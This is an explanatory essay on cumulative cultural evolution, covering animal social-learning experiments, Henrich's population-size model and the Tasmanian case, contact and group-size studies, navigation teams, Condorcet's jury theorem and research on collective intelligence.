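Two experiments published in March 2024 are evidence that some nonhuman animals can learn from others what they could not have worked out alone. Many researchers had thought that only humans could do this.

Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box of sugar solution. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. The experimenters then taught some bees to open the box, but only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Of 15 other bees that foraged alongside these demonstrators, five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

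van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None of them managed this in three months. The experimenters then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned after watching at least nine successful attempts. It was still a hard task, and one chimpanzee watched 406 successes without ever learning.

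Some researchers doubt that apes copy techniques at all. They think each ape reinvents behaviours that any member of its species could work out, and they call this range of behaviours the "zone of latent solutions". They point out that captive chimpanzees have learned to crack nuts without seeing others do it. The sanctuary experiment is hard to explain this way, although three months of failure can't prove that no chimpanzee would ever have found the solution.

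In both experiments, however, humans invented the technique and trained the first animals to use it. Neither experiment tracked a series of improvements over generations. The experiments therefore show that these animals have an ability that cumulative culture in the strict sense requires, but they do not show the animals accumulating improvements.

The evidence of accumulation is better under the looser definition. Humpback whale songs change, spread between groups and become more complex over time, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). The homing pigeons also improved their routes over several generations, but this may not take much intelligence. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the effect in a computer model with simulated travellers that lacked sophisticated communication or thought.

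### Why human culture keeps going

If other animals also accumulate improvements, something else must explain why only humans developed complex technology. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) raised this problem and connected it with research on open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that can produce new things indefinitely. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that open-endedness is the main difference. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with other kinds of inheritance, such as parents' non-genetic effects on their offspring. They concluded that neither cumulative change nor high-fidelity transmission is unique to humans, but that human culture has an unlimited range of possible variation.

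Morgan told ASU News that the way other animals think about what they are doing may limit how much their cultures can accumulate. To make breakfast for his sons, for example, he has to get out the bowls and pots, put in the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these subgoals has its own steps. Animals may find it hard to imagine subgoals or long sequences, so their cultures eventually stop accumulating. People can always combine shorter procedures into longer ones.

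Accurate copying still matters under this hypothesis, because long procedures are harder to pass on. A learner with a 95% chance of getting each step right will complete a two-step procedure correctly about 90% of the time, but a 20-step procedure only 36% of the time. Bees and humans might therefore copy each step equally well and still differ greatly in what they could pass on. Humans can also compensate for mistakes if they understand what a step is for and notice when it is missing.

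The ability to build long procedures does not by itself explain why people keep finding new uses for them. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, suggest that technology and goals have to develop together. Cars, for instance, created a need for traffic lights. In their model, a string of ones and zeros represents a society's technology, and another string represents its needs, problems and goals. Longer strings stand for more complexity. The closer the match between the two strings, the more effective the technology is. The society's resources in each generation are

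*R* = *G* × *E* − *T* × (1 − *E*)

where *G* is the length of the goal string, *T* is the length of the technology string and *E* is the quality of the match, from 0 to 1. If both strings have ten digits and the match is 0.8, the society earns 8 − 2 = 6. If both have 100 digits and the match is still 0.8, it earns 60. It can therefore become richer by taking on more goals, provided that its technology keeps up. If the match falls to 0.5, it earns nothing.

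The society uses resources to make further changes to either string. Each change adds, removes or flips a digit at random. The society adopts it either by selection, because it improves the match, or by chance, regardless of whether it does. Winters and Charbonneau varied the balance between selection and chance for each string.

About 98% of the simulated societies ran out of resources. When random change dominated, technology and goals drifted apart. When there was almost no random change, many societies survived for a while but stayed simple, with about 11 digits in each string, because their goals had adapted to the technology they already had. Open-ended growth required strong selection on both the technology and goal strings, with enough random change to keep disrupting the match between them. Even with the settings that most often avoided collapse, only about 11% of societies reached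 the 10,000th generation.

The 98% includes many settings in which nearly everything happened by chance, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. The simulated societies also could not trade or learn from each other, and the formula assumes that more complex goals can yield more resources. Still, accumulation can stop in this model even when nobody forgets anything, because a society that only wants what it can already do has little reason to change. Lewis and Laland's model does not examine this possibility. The solitary learner that never died or forgot could have the same problem, and would need a source of new goals as well as a good memory.

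## How population size and contact affect what a society knows

According to the collective-brain hypothesis, a large society usually learns more than a small one. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, writes that larger and better-connected populations accumulate culture faster and can sustain more complex tools, languages and institutions. We can't use Lewis and Laland's model or Winters and Charbonneau's to test whether population size has this effect, because neither includes individual people.

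Larger populations and more contact between people could increase what a society knows. If one person in a thousand has a useful idea each year, a society of 10,000 gets ten ideas and a society of 100,000 gets a hundred. A skill that many people know is less likely to disappear when a few of them die. People who meet others with different skills can combine them, as someone combined a screw with a lever to make a bench vise. A learner with more people to choose from can also find a better one to copy.

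A large population could be especially valuable when people combine existing inventions, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of things to combine. In the computer model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, the number of tools from single inventions grows with the square of the population, and the number from combinations grows with its fourth power. One population would therefore have twice as many single inventions, and eight times as many combined ones, as two isolated populations of half the size put together. The exact powers depend on the model's rules, but similar rules also favour the single, larger population.

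### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, focused on whom learners choose to copy. For example, *N* people might make fishing nets, some better than others, with every learner trying to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than she does, and the most common result is *a* points below her skill, where *a* is large if the skill is hard to copy. The results also vary, and *b* measures how much. It is large if learners make very different mistakes and guesses. Because of this variation, a few lucky or inventive learners end up better than she was.

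Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the curve peaks at *m*, the average skill is *m* + 0.577*b*. The best of *N* people has an average skill of *m* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The learners who copy that person then have an average skill of

*m* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *a* + 0.577*b*.

Subtracting the old average leaves

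change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss in copying. The second is the gain that comes from having varied results and copying the best of them. The two are equal when

*N* = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

The skill improves over the generations if there are more learners than this. If there are fewer, it gets worse until people are left with a version that is easier to learn. The table shows this break-even number for three levels of difficulty, and the change per generation in Henrich's two example populations.

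| Difficulty (*a*/*b*) | Break-even number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87*b* | +0.48*b* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87*b* | −0.52*b* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13*b* | −1.52*b* |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by e, or about 2.7. A society of 1,000 learners would get better at the first skill and worse at the second, even though its members are as clever as anyone else. Doubling the population raises the difficulty a society can sustain by only 0.69 points, so each additional person helps less than the one before.

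The model also implies that people need a large population to maintain a skill because they copy badly. If learners did as well as their teacher on average, *a* would equal 0.577*b* and the break-even number of people would be one. The model represents other people's new ideas only as lucky variation around one person's skill.

### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. He halves that number because men and women learned different crafts, and excludes children and older people, leaving about 800 learners for any one skill.

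Those Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets. At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared from sites across the island by about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Over the same period their stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that a small population can keep improving its simpler skills.

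Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had better options than clothing and fish, since grease might have protected them better from the cold and seals might have been better food. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and also hunted seals, but they still sewed clothes, fished with nets and spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. They had at least twice the Tasmanians' population and had contact with larger groups to the north. In a comparison of 23 hunter-gatherer peoples, the Tasmanians tied with the Tiwi for the simplest food-getting tools. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, and they had little contact with the mainland.

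These comparisons make climate a poor explanation. Archaeologists also dispute how much the Tasmanians lost. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. Another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, although Henrich points out that seal bones remain in the record after the fish bones stop.

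Henrich thinks, partly from wear on the bone tools, that people used some of them to sew warm clothing, so their disappearance could reflect the loss of a more difficult skill. He accepts that the Tasmanians may never have had boomerangs and several other items. Their absence would then be evidence that a small, isolated population accumulates knowledge slowly, but not that it loses what it has. Tasmania fits the model, but it is a single case with a disputed record.

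### Pacific islands and the penny post

Pacific islands allow a better test, because there are many of them and the sea limits contact. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and each tool's working parts. According to the columnist Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, the most populous group Ridley mentions, had about 275,000 people.

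Ten groups is a small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that the fishing data do not support Henrich's model. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern in 40 societies that farmed or herded on a small scale. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many tools they had for getting food, and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of running short of food did not help predict either.

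Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who have more time to practise a difficult craft. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of these studies controlled for specialisation. A large population might therefore have better tools because it can support full-time toolmakers, rather than because learners have a better choice of people to copy. Either explanation supports the achievement claim, because in both the best tools depend on many people.

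Researchers can study contact more directly when it changes and population size does not. Before 1840, the price of sending a letter in Britain depended on distance and was often high. The Uniform Penny Post then let people send a letter anywhere in the country for a penny, which reduced the cost much more on some routes than on others. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* used these differences to estimate the effects of cheaper postage, and found that it increased both the exchange of scientific knowledge (measured by citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, a leading scientific journal) and the development of new technology (measured by patents).

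Researchers at Berkeley later studied a 19th-century reform of the US postal service. Quartz's *What a 19th century post office reform teaches us about urban innovation* reports that cities with reformed post offices were about 50% more likely to have filed any joint patents. The British and American studies are good evidence that contact helps people produce new knowledge, but they cover literate societies with patents and journals. Most of the argument about the collective brain concerns much smaller groups without writing.

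### Larger groups in experiments

Experimenters can change the size of a group while keeping the task the same. Derex and colleagues (2013) had people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, and members of larger groups made better ones. Participants had been shown how to make both a simple tool with a lower payoff and a complex one with a higher payoff. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) reports that small groups were much more likely to switch to the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to use the complex one. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) found that people maintained image-editing and knot-tying skills better when they could learn from more demonstrators.

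Participants in both experiments could pick out the most successful person and ignore the rest. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues removed that option. They had 543 Australian students make paper planes, alone or in chains of eight generations. Each student in a chain had to inspect every plane from the previous generation, which consisted of one, two or four people. Students in larger groups got more time, so that they could spend the same time on each plane as those in smaller groups.

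| Whose planes the students saw | Change in flight distance from first to eighth round |
|---|---|
| Only their own | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor's | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors' | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors' | −0.23 m |

This experiment, unlike Caldwell and Millen's, included students who practised alone. They did about as well as the best chains, so social learning gave no advantage over practising alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because each student working alone made eight planes, while each member of a chain made only one.

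The larger groups did have some of the advantages that the collective-brain hypothesis predicts. Their planes varied more, and their best first-generation planes flew farther. Students in every kind of chain also tended to copy the better planes more closely. But the more planes they saw, the less their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that the students could not keep so much in mind at once.

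In Henrich's equation, the loss in copying (*a*) stays the same when the population (*N*) increases. In this experiment, the loss apparently grew with the number of people to watch, and cancelled out the benefit of having a better plane to copy. A larger population may therefore help only if learners can find the best person to copy without studying everyone. Outside the laboratory, people often do this by reputation, paying attention to whoever others are already learning from.

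### When more contact hurts

When learners can easily find the best person to copy, they may all copy the same one, which can create a different problem. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with a computer game about finding a cure for a virus. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, and put them in 24 groups of six.

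Each student had 72 tries at mixing three ingredients into a remedy. Some mixtures unlocked new ingredients, which made better remedies possible and could unlock further ingredients. Discoveries followed two separate lines, A and B, and a group could start with either. To get past the third stage, the group had to combine the third ingredients from lines A and B.

In half of the groups, everyone saw all the others' remedies after each try. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Students in these groups saw only their partner's remedies at first, but from the 36th try on, some visited other pairs.

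The fully connected groups did better early on. But once somebody made progress on one line, the others copied it and had little reason to try the other line, where the first remedies were worse. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 tries. None of the 12 discovered both third-stage ingredients. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, because different pairs had followed different lines before they met, and all seven then combined the two ingredients. In three of the other five groups, all the pairs happened to follow the same line.

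Henrich's model can't produce this result because it measures everyone on a single scale of skill, so copying the best person can't lead a population away from a more promising approach. The experiment, though, can't show how groups lose knowledge, because the students could copy a remedy perfectly and had no trouble remembering it. Derex and Boyd expect small, isolated groups in real life to lose more knowledge, so they think the best amount of contact is somewhere between isolation and full contact. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) supports this with a computer model in which culture accumulated most at an intermediate level of separation.

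The benefit also depends on the problem. Derex and Boyd designed their game so that a group had to combine two lines of discovery to progress beyond a certain point. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, students searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and well-connected groups did better. Students could jump to any point on the map at any time, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could still find a better one by chance.

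Some hunter-gatherers live in partly connected groups like those in Derex and Boyd's game. The BaYaka of Central Africa, for example, live in camps that occasionally exchange knowledge. Whiten and colleagues report a study in which the BaYaka used 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew all of them. In a simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations maintained more skills, but better-connected ones became very good at a few skills and lost variety. How much a population knows therefore depends on both its size and how much its members' knowledge differs.

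### The dispute over hunter-gatherers

Vaesen and colleagues reject the population explanation for Tasmania and for prehistory in general. They first question its assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, since children in many small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or copied whatever was most common, larger populations were no more skilled.

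They then found eight studies of real societies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation. The studies of Pacific islands and of food producers supported the population hypothesis, but the other six did not. In four of those six, complexity was related only to environmental risk, and in a fifth it was related to both risk and how often people moved. According to the risk hypothesis, people make more elaborate tools where failing to get food would be more dangerous, because such tools work better. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support this hypothesis, and that Henrich's model works only if some people have implausibly high levels of skill.

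Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published a reply later in 2016. They noted that Henrich's original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, and their parents otherwise, average skill changes by

*p*[−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Change is slower, but the break-even population is the same unless *p* is zero, and the reply gives evidence that *p* is not zero. Among the Aka of Central Africa, for example, people learn most skills from their parents, but boys and young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Learners might keep a parent's method until they meet someone clearly better, which is more likely in a large population.

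The reply's main objection to the six negative studies is that they used the wrong population. Henrich's *N* is the number of people who share knowledge, which a census of one community does not measure. Several of the studies used data on Native American groups in the western United States and treated neighbours as separate cases, including nine groups of Shoshone who intermarried and held yearly rituals together. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same shell money. Counting each group separately is like comparing the number of tools in different American cities, where people can buy nearly anything however many others live there. The reply adds that some of the negative studies used nearly the same data, and that one did not test the hypothesis at all.

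This is a good explanation of how the studies could have missed a real effect. But if the population figures for hunter-gatherers are unreliable, the figures for food producers may be too, which would weaken a result that supports the hypothesis. Defenders could also dismiss any future negative result by saying that nobody measured contact properly. This objection applies less to the Pacific study, because islands have clearer boundaries, and to the postal studies, because they look at contact directly.

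Both sides also judge complexity mainly by counting parts, while Henrich's model is about how hard something is to copy. A basket may have few parts and still take years to learn to make well.

Risk and contact need not be rival explanations. One of the negative studies found that Texan hunter-gatherers made more varied stone points when risk was higher, and that population made no difference. But Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that these hunter-gatherers had got the bow and arrow from other peoples. Risk can give people a reason to want a better weapon without giving them the knowledge to make one. Vaesen and colleagues agree that risk is probably not a universal explanation, since some studies have not found its effect.

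*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) describes the evidence on the effect of population size as conflicting and notes that size may matter more in food-producing societies than among hunter-gatherers. The evidence that contact produces new knowledge is stronger than the evidence that every increase in population does.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues describe a study by Bell (2015) that measured *a* and *b* among women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. The women preferred to learn from skilled weavers, and their results followed the lopsided curve that Henrich had assumed. Bell's estimates suggest that the skill could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and began to reconstruct it from a tattered old specimen in a museum. Henrich's model does not allow for such a recovery, because everyone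 in it learns from living people.

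## How institutions and specialisation add to what individuals can do

The Tongan weavers could begin to recover their lost technique because a museum had kept an old specimen. Storing knowledge is one of four jobs that institutions do. They also catch mistakes, reward people who contribute something others can use, and divide up tasks so that nobody has to master them all. One institution can do several of these jobs. A patent office, for example, stores descriptions of inventions and rewards inventors with a temporary monopoly for publishing them.

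People divided tasks long before they had museums or patents. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that the earliest division was probably between men and women, and that some people also specialised in medicinal plants or in crafts such as making arrows and skin boats. Institutions make a division of tasks last longer because their roles outlive the people who fill them. Those people don't have to understand the whole system. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without knowing what the accounts did for the wider economy.

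### A position fix on a naval ship

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describes his study of how navy crews navigate. His main example is the USS Palau, a helicopter carrier, in San Diego harbour. On the open sea, one person usually navigates alone. Near land, the crew needs a new position about every three minutes, and a team of up to ten people takes over. Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that the calculations can then be too much for any one person.

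Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how two sailors, one on each side of the ship, aim telescopic sights at three landmarks the team has already chosen. They read each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees, from a scale connected to the ship's gyrocompass. They report the numbers by intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing on the chart. If a lighthouse has a bearing of 040, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs from the lighthouse in the opposite direction, 220.

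The team always draws three bearing lines. Two would be enough to give a position, but they would still cross if one were wrong, and nobody would notice the error. Three accurate lines form a small triangle. If a sailor misreads the bearing of a landmark three nautical miles away by ten degrees, the line will be about half a mile out and the triangle will be much too big. The plotter can't tell from the triangle alone which bearing is wrong, but the team can compare the position with radar readings and with the depth of the water, which another sailor measures at the same time.

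Seifert and Hutchins were surprised by how many errors the teams made, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them, so someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected there were many. One reason is that sailors learn to take readings before they learn to process them, so the person who receives a number has usually done the sender's job and knows how it can go wrong. Nobody seems to have planned this. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes. If the evaluator helped with the calculations, the team might make fewer errors, but fewer people would be free to notice the rest.

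Correcting mistakes also trains the team's replacements. In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how far west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He measured from the harbour and marked the distance the ship could cover in four hours. A more experienced sailor saw this on the chart and pointed out that going that far would make the ship late. The novice should have taken the four hours, subtracted the time needed to get home from the ship's current position, and halved the remainder. A ship one hour from harbour could go west for another hour and a half, then take two and a half hours to return.

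Dividing the work also has a disadvantage. The sailors at the sights tend to treat a bearing as three digits to read out rather than a direction, so they miss mistakes they could have caught by picturing where the landmark was. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing them the full circle of the compass instead of a small part.

An experienced navigator could do every job in the cycle, but not all within three minutes. The team therefore adds speed and checking more than knowledge. Most of the additional knowledge is in the charts and instruments, which other people developed over centuries. But Hutchins also describes Micronesian navigators who cross the ocean without charts. They watch nearby islands against the movement of the sun and stars, and where there is no real island, they imagine one to steer by.

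### Why many judgments can be better than one

A navigation team can check its bearings against the depth of the water, but a jury often has only its members' opinions to compare. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His theorem applies when there are two possible answers, each member has the same chance *p* of choosing the right one, and their judgments are independent, meaning that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.

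For example, each of three members might be right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of members *n*, the probability is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. As the group grows, the result gets closer and closer to 100%, even though nobody in it has become any wiser. Individual mistakes go in both directions, and in a large group the slight tendency to be right outweighs them.

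The result is very different if members' judgments are not always independent. In the last column below, all members make the same judgment half the time, perhaps because they have read the same newspaper, and judge independently the rest of the time. Each is still right 60% of the time.

| Members | Majority right if all judgments are independent | Majority right if members share one judgment half of the time |
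|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.99% | 80% |

When members share a judgment, the group is only as accurate as one member, who is right 60% of the time. If they share a judgment half the time, the group's accuracy can't exceed 80% (half of 60% plus half of 100%), however many members it has. Mistakes that members share are called correlated errors, and adding members does not cancel them out. Making the members more independent helps much more than adding similar ones. A group of 101 that shared its judgment only a quarter of the time would be right 88% of the time, while adding 900 members to a group of 101 that shared its judgment half the time would improve its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

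The conclusions of Condorcet's jury theorem, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge ones are practically infallible, are controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real jurors are not independent in the way Condorcet assumed, because they all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors will not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, also see a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. Experts who trained together, for example, may each judge better than an amateur but can share their teachers' mistakes.

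Adding a different kind of evidence can be better than adding more of the same. The sailors on the Palau read all their bearings from scales connected to one gyrocompass, so a fault in it would affect every bearing. A depth reading would check for that fault better than a fourth bearing. Copies of one AI system could make correlated errors for a similar reason.

### Discussion and the Wason selection task

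Condorcet's theorem implies that when members are usually wrong, a majority vote makes the group less accurate than its members. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 members will be right only 2% of the time. Discussion can do much better, because one person with a good argument can change everyone else's mind.

Psychologists have studied this with a puzzle that Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

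In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If five people each had a 9% chance, a majority vote would be right less than 1% of the time. Even if groups always adopted the right answer when one member had it, only about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would succeed. The groups must therefore have done more than adopt an answer that one member already had. By criticising each other's reasons, people worked out an answer that many of them would not have reached alone.

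Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade other people and to judge the arguments they make. This would explain why people easily find reasons for what they already believe but are better at finding flaws in what someone else says. A person reasoning alone has nobody to point out the flaws, but in a group this bias can be useful because each member looks for evidence for their own side. Henrich and Muthukrishna suggest that courts, legislatures and scientific journals take advantage of this by making people defend their positions against opponents.

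The card experiment supports the claim that people reason better in groups, but it is weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved, because a faculty that evolved for solving practical problems would also benefit from a second opinion. Hunters who infer an animal's movements from its tracks argue about the evidence, but they also use their reasoning to find the animal. The puzzle is also easy to settle by discussion, because anyone who hears the explanation can see that it is right, whereas a group deciding whether to start a business can't check its answer so easily.

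### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether groups that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, as individuals do. They had 699 people work in groups on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources.

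In the first study, 40 groups of three did five tasks. The average correlation between their scores on different tasks was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single factor, meaning one underlying score for each group, accounted for 43% of the variation across the tasks. This factor also predicted how well the groups then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated only 0.18 with the group's success at checkers, which could have been chance. A second study of 152 groups of two to five people gave similar results, with one factor accounting for 44% of the variation.

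The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because the leading factor would account for at least 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated. The threshold in Woolley and colleagues' own test for chance was about 28%, and the result was still well above that. They then looked for what made some groups better than others.

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with its collective intelligence score |
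|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unequal turns in conversation | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means skill at judging people's feelings from pictures of their eyes. Women scored higher on this test, which accounted for most of the apparent benefit of having more women in a group. However, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many people score near the top of the test, so it may not tell them apart well. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the group's score.

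In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some people had not tried hard, which could make unrelated tasks look related because a group that makes no effort will do badly at all of them. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the data did not support this explanation, but agreed that researchers needed better measures.

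Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then combined the available studies of whether the factor predicts performance on a separate task, and found an average correlation of 0.26 across 857 groups. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, but this was based on just 366 groups, and three earlier reviews of group performance had put it at 0.28. They also noticed that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. One independent team, Bates and Gupta, found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

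*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies. It found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together was the best predictor of a group's score, ahead of their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, report that the average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and that the factor accounted for 44% of the variation, almost the same as in 2010. They object that Riedl's team used only its own studies and left out published ones that had mostly come to different conclusions. The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out bias from the choice of studies.

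Other evidence suggests that a single factor is too simple. Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted their data better, although they had only 29 groups. They also describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues in which a single factor appeared for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but not for more open-ended ones. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) returned to the 1,356 groups and found strong support for a model with three components: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

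There is fairly good evidence that groups that do well on one structured task tend to do well on others. It is less clear how much of this comes from how they cooperate and how much from their members' abilities. The studies compare groups with each other, so they can't show whether a group does better than its best member would alone.

### When groups do worse

Groups can do worse than individuals when members copy each other too early. For example, one member of a large group might speak first, and each of the others might have a one-in-five chance of adopting that person's opinion instead of their own. If everyone's own judgment is right 60% of the time, only 48% of the others will vote for the right answer when the first speaker is wrong, so the majority will be wrong too. The group will be right only as often as the first speaker, however many members it has. With members this reliable,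 a large group loses its advantage once the chance of copying the first speaker exceeds one in six.

This kind of herding explains some otherwise odd rules. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that in both the Canadian Supreme Court and the Great Sanhedrin, the assembly of ancient Israel, the lowest-ranking members gave their opinions first, before hearing their seniors' views. Secret ballots protect voters in a similar way. France put the secret ballot in its constitution in 1795, and in 1856 Tasmania introduced practical rules to guarantee secrecy. Most countries now use those rules.

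People may also contribute less when others will do the work, which economists call free-riding. In *Many hands make light the work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who believed one other person was shouting with them made 82% as much noise as when alone, and those who believed five others were shouting made 74%. Six people still make more noise than one, but a group that has to think carefully may do worse than one person with sole responsibility if everyone assumes someone else has checked the figures.

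A group can also have the right answer and not use it, because the person who knows it is afraid to speak or gets no chance to. This fits the finding that groups with less equal speaking turns tended to score lower, although people may also talk less when they have little to contribute. Formal debate makes it someone's job to disagree. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that both experts and non-experts underestimate how much argument helps, so groups may not think to arrange it.

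### Science

Science depends on all four jobs that institutions do. Researchers specialise in different fields, journals and libraries store what they find, and referees and rival laboratories look for mistakes. The main reward is credit, which usually goes to whoever publishes first. Scientists who keep a discovery secret risk losing the credit, so they have a reason to share it even with people who did nothing to help.

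Institutions that divide work, store knowledge and reward expertise also need effective ways to catch errors. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, dream interpreters helped Chinese emperors make important decisions for more than 2,000 years, and official records appeared to confirm that the dreams were accurate. The institution had trained experts, written records and powerful employers, but it preserved a mistake. Modern science has different rules about evidence. A physicist may propose a new particle to explain a puzzling result, but can't cite a dream, a sacred text or the authority of an ancient sage to support it.

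Scientists also inherit these rules, which can make a whole field reject a good idea. Followers of Descartes criticised Newton's theory of gravity because it let objects affect each other across a distance without touching. Rewards can also discourage scientists from checking old results, because they usually get more credit for new ones. Checking by other teams mattered in the research on collective intelligence. The original team's repeat experiments all succeeded, so the doubts about the factor would be much harder to see if no other team had repeated them.

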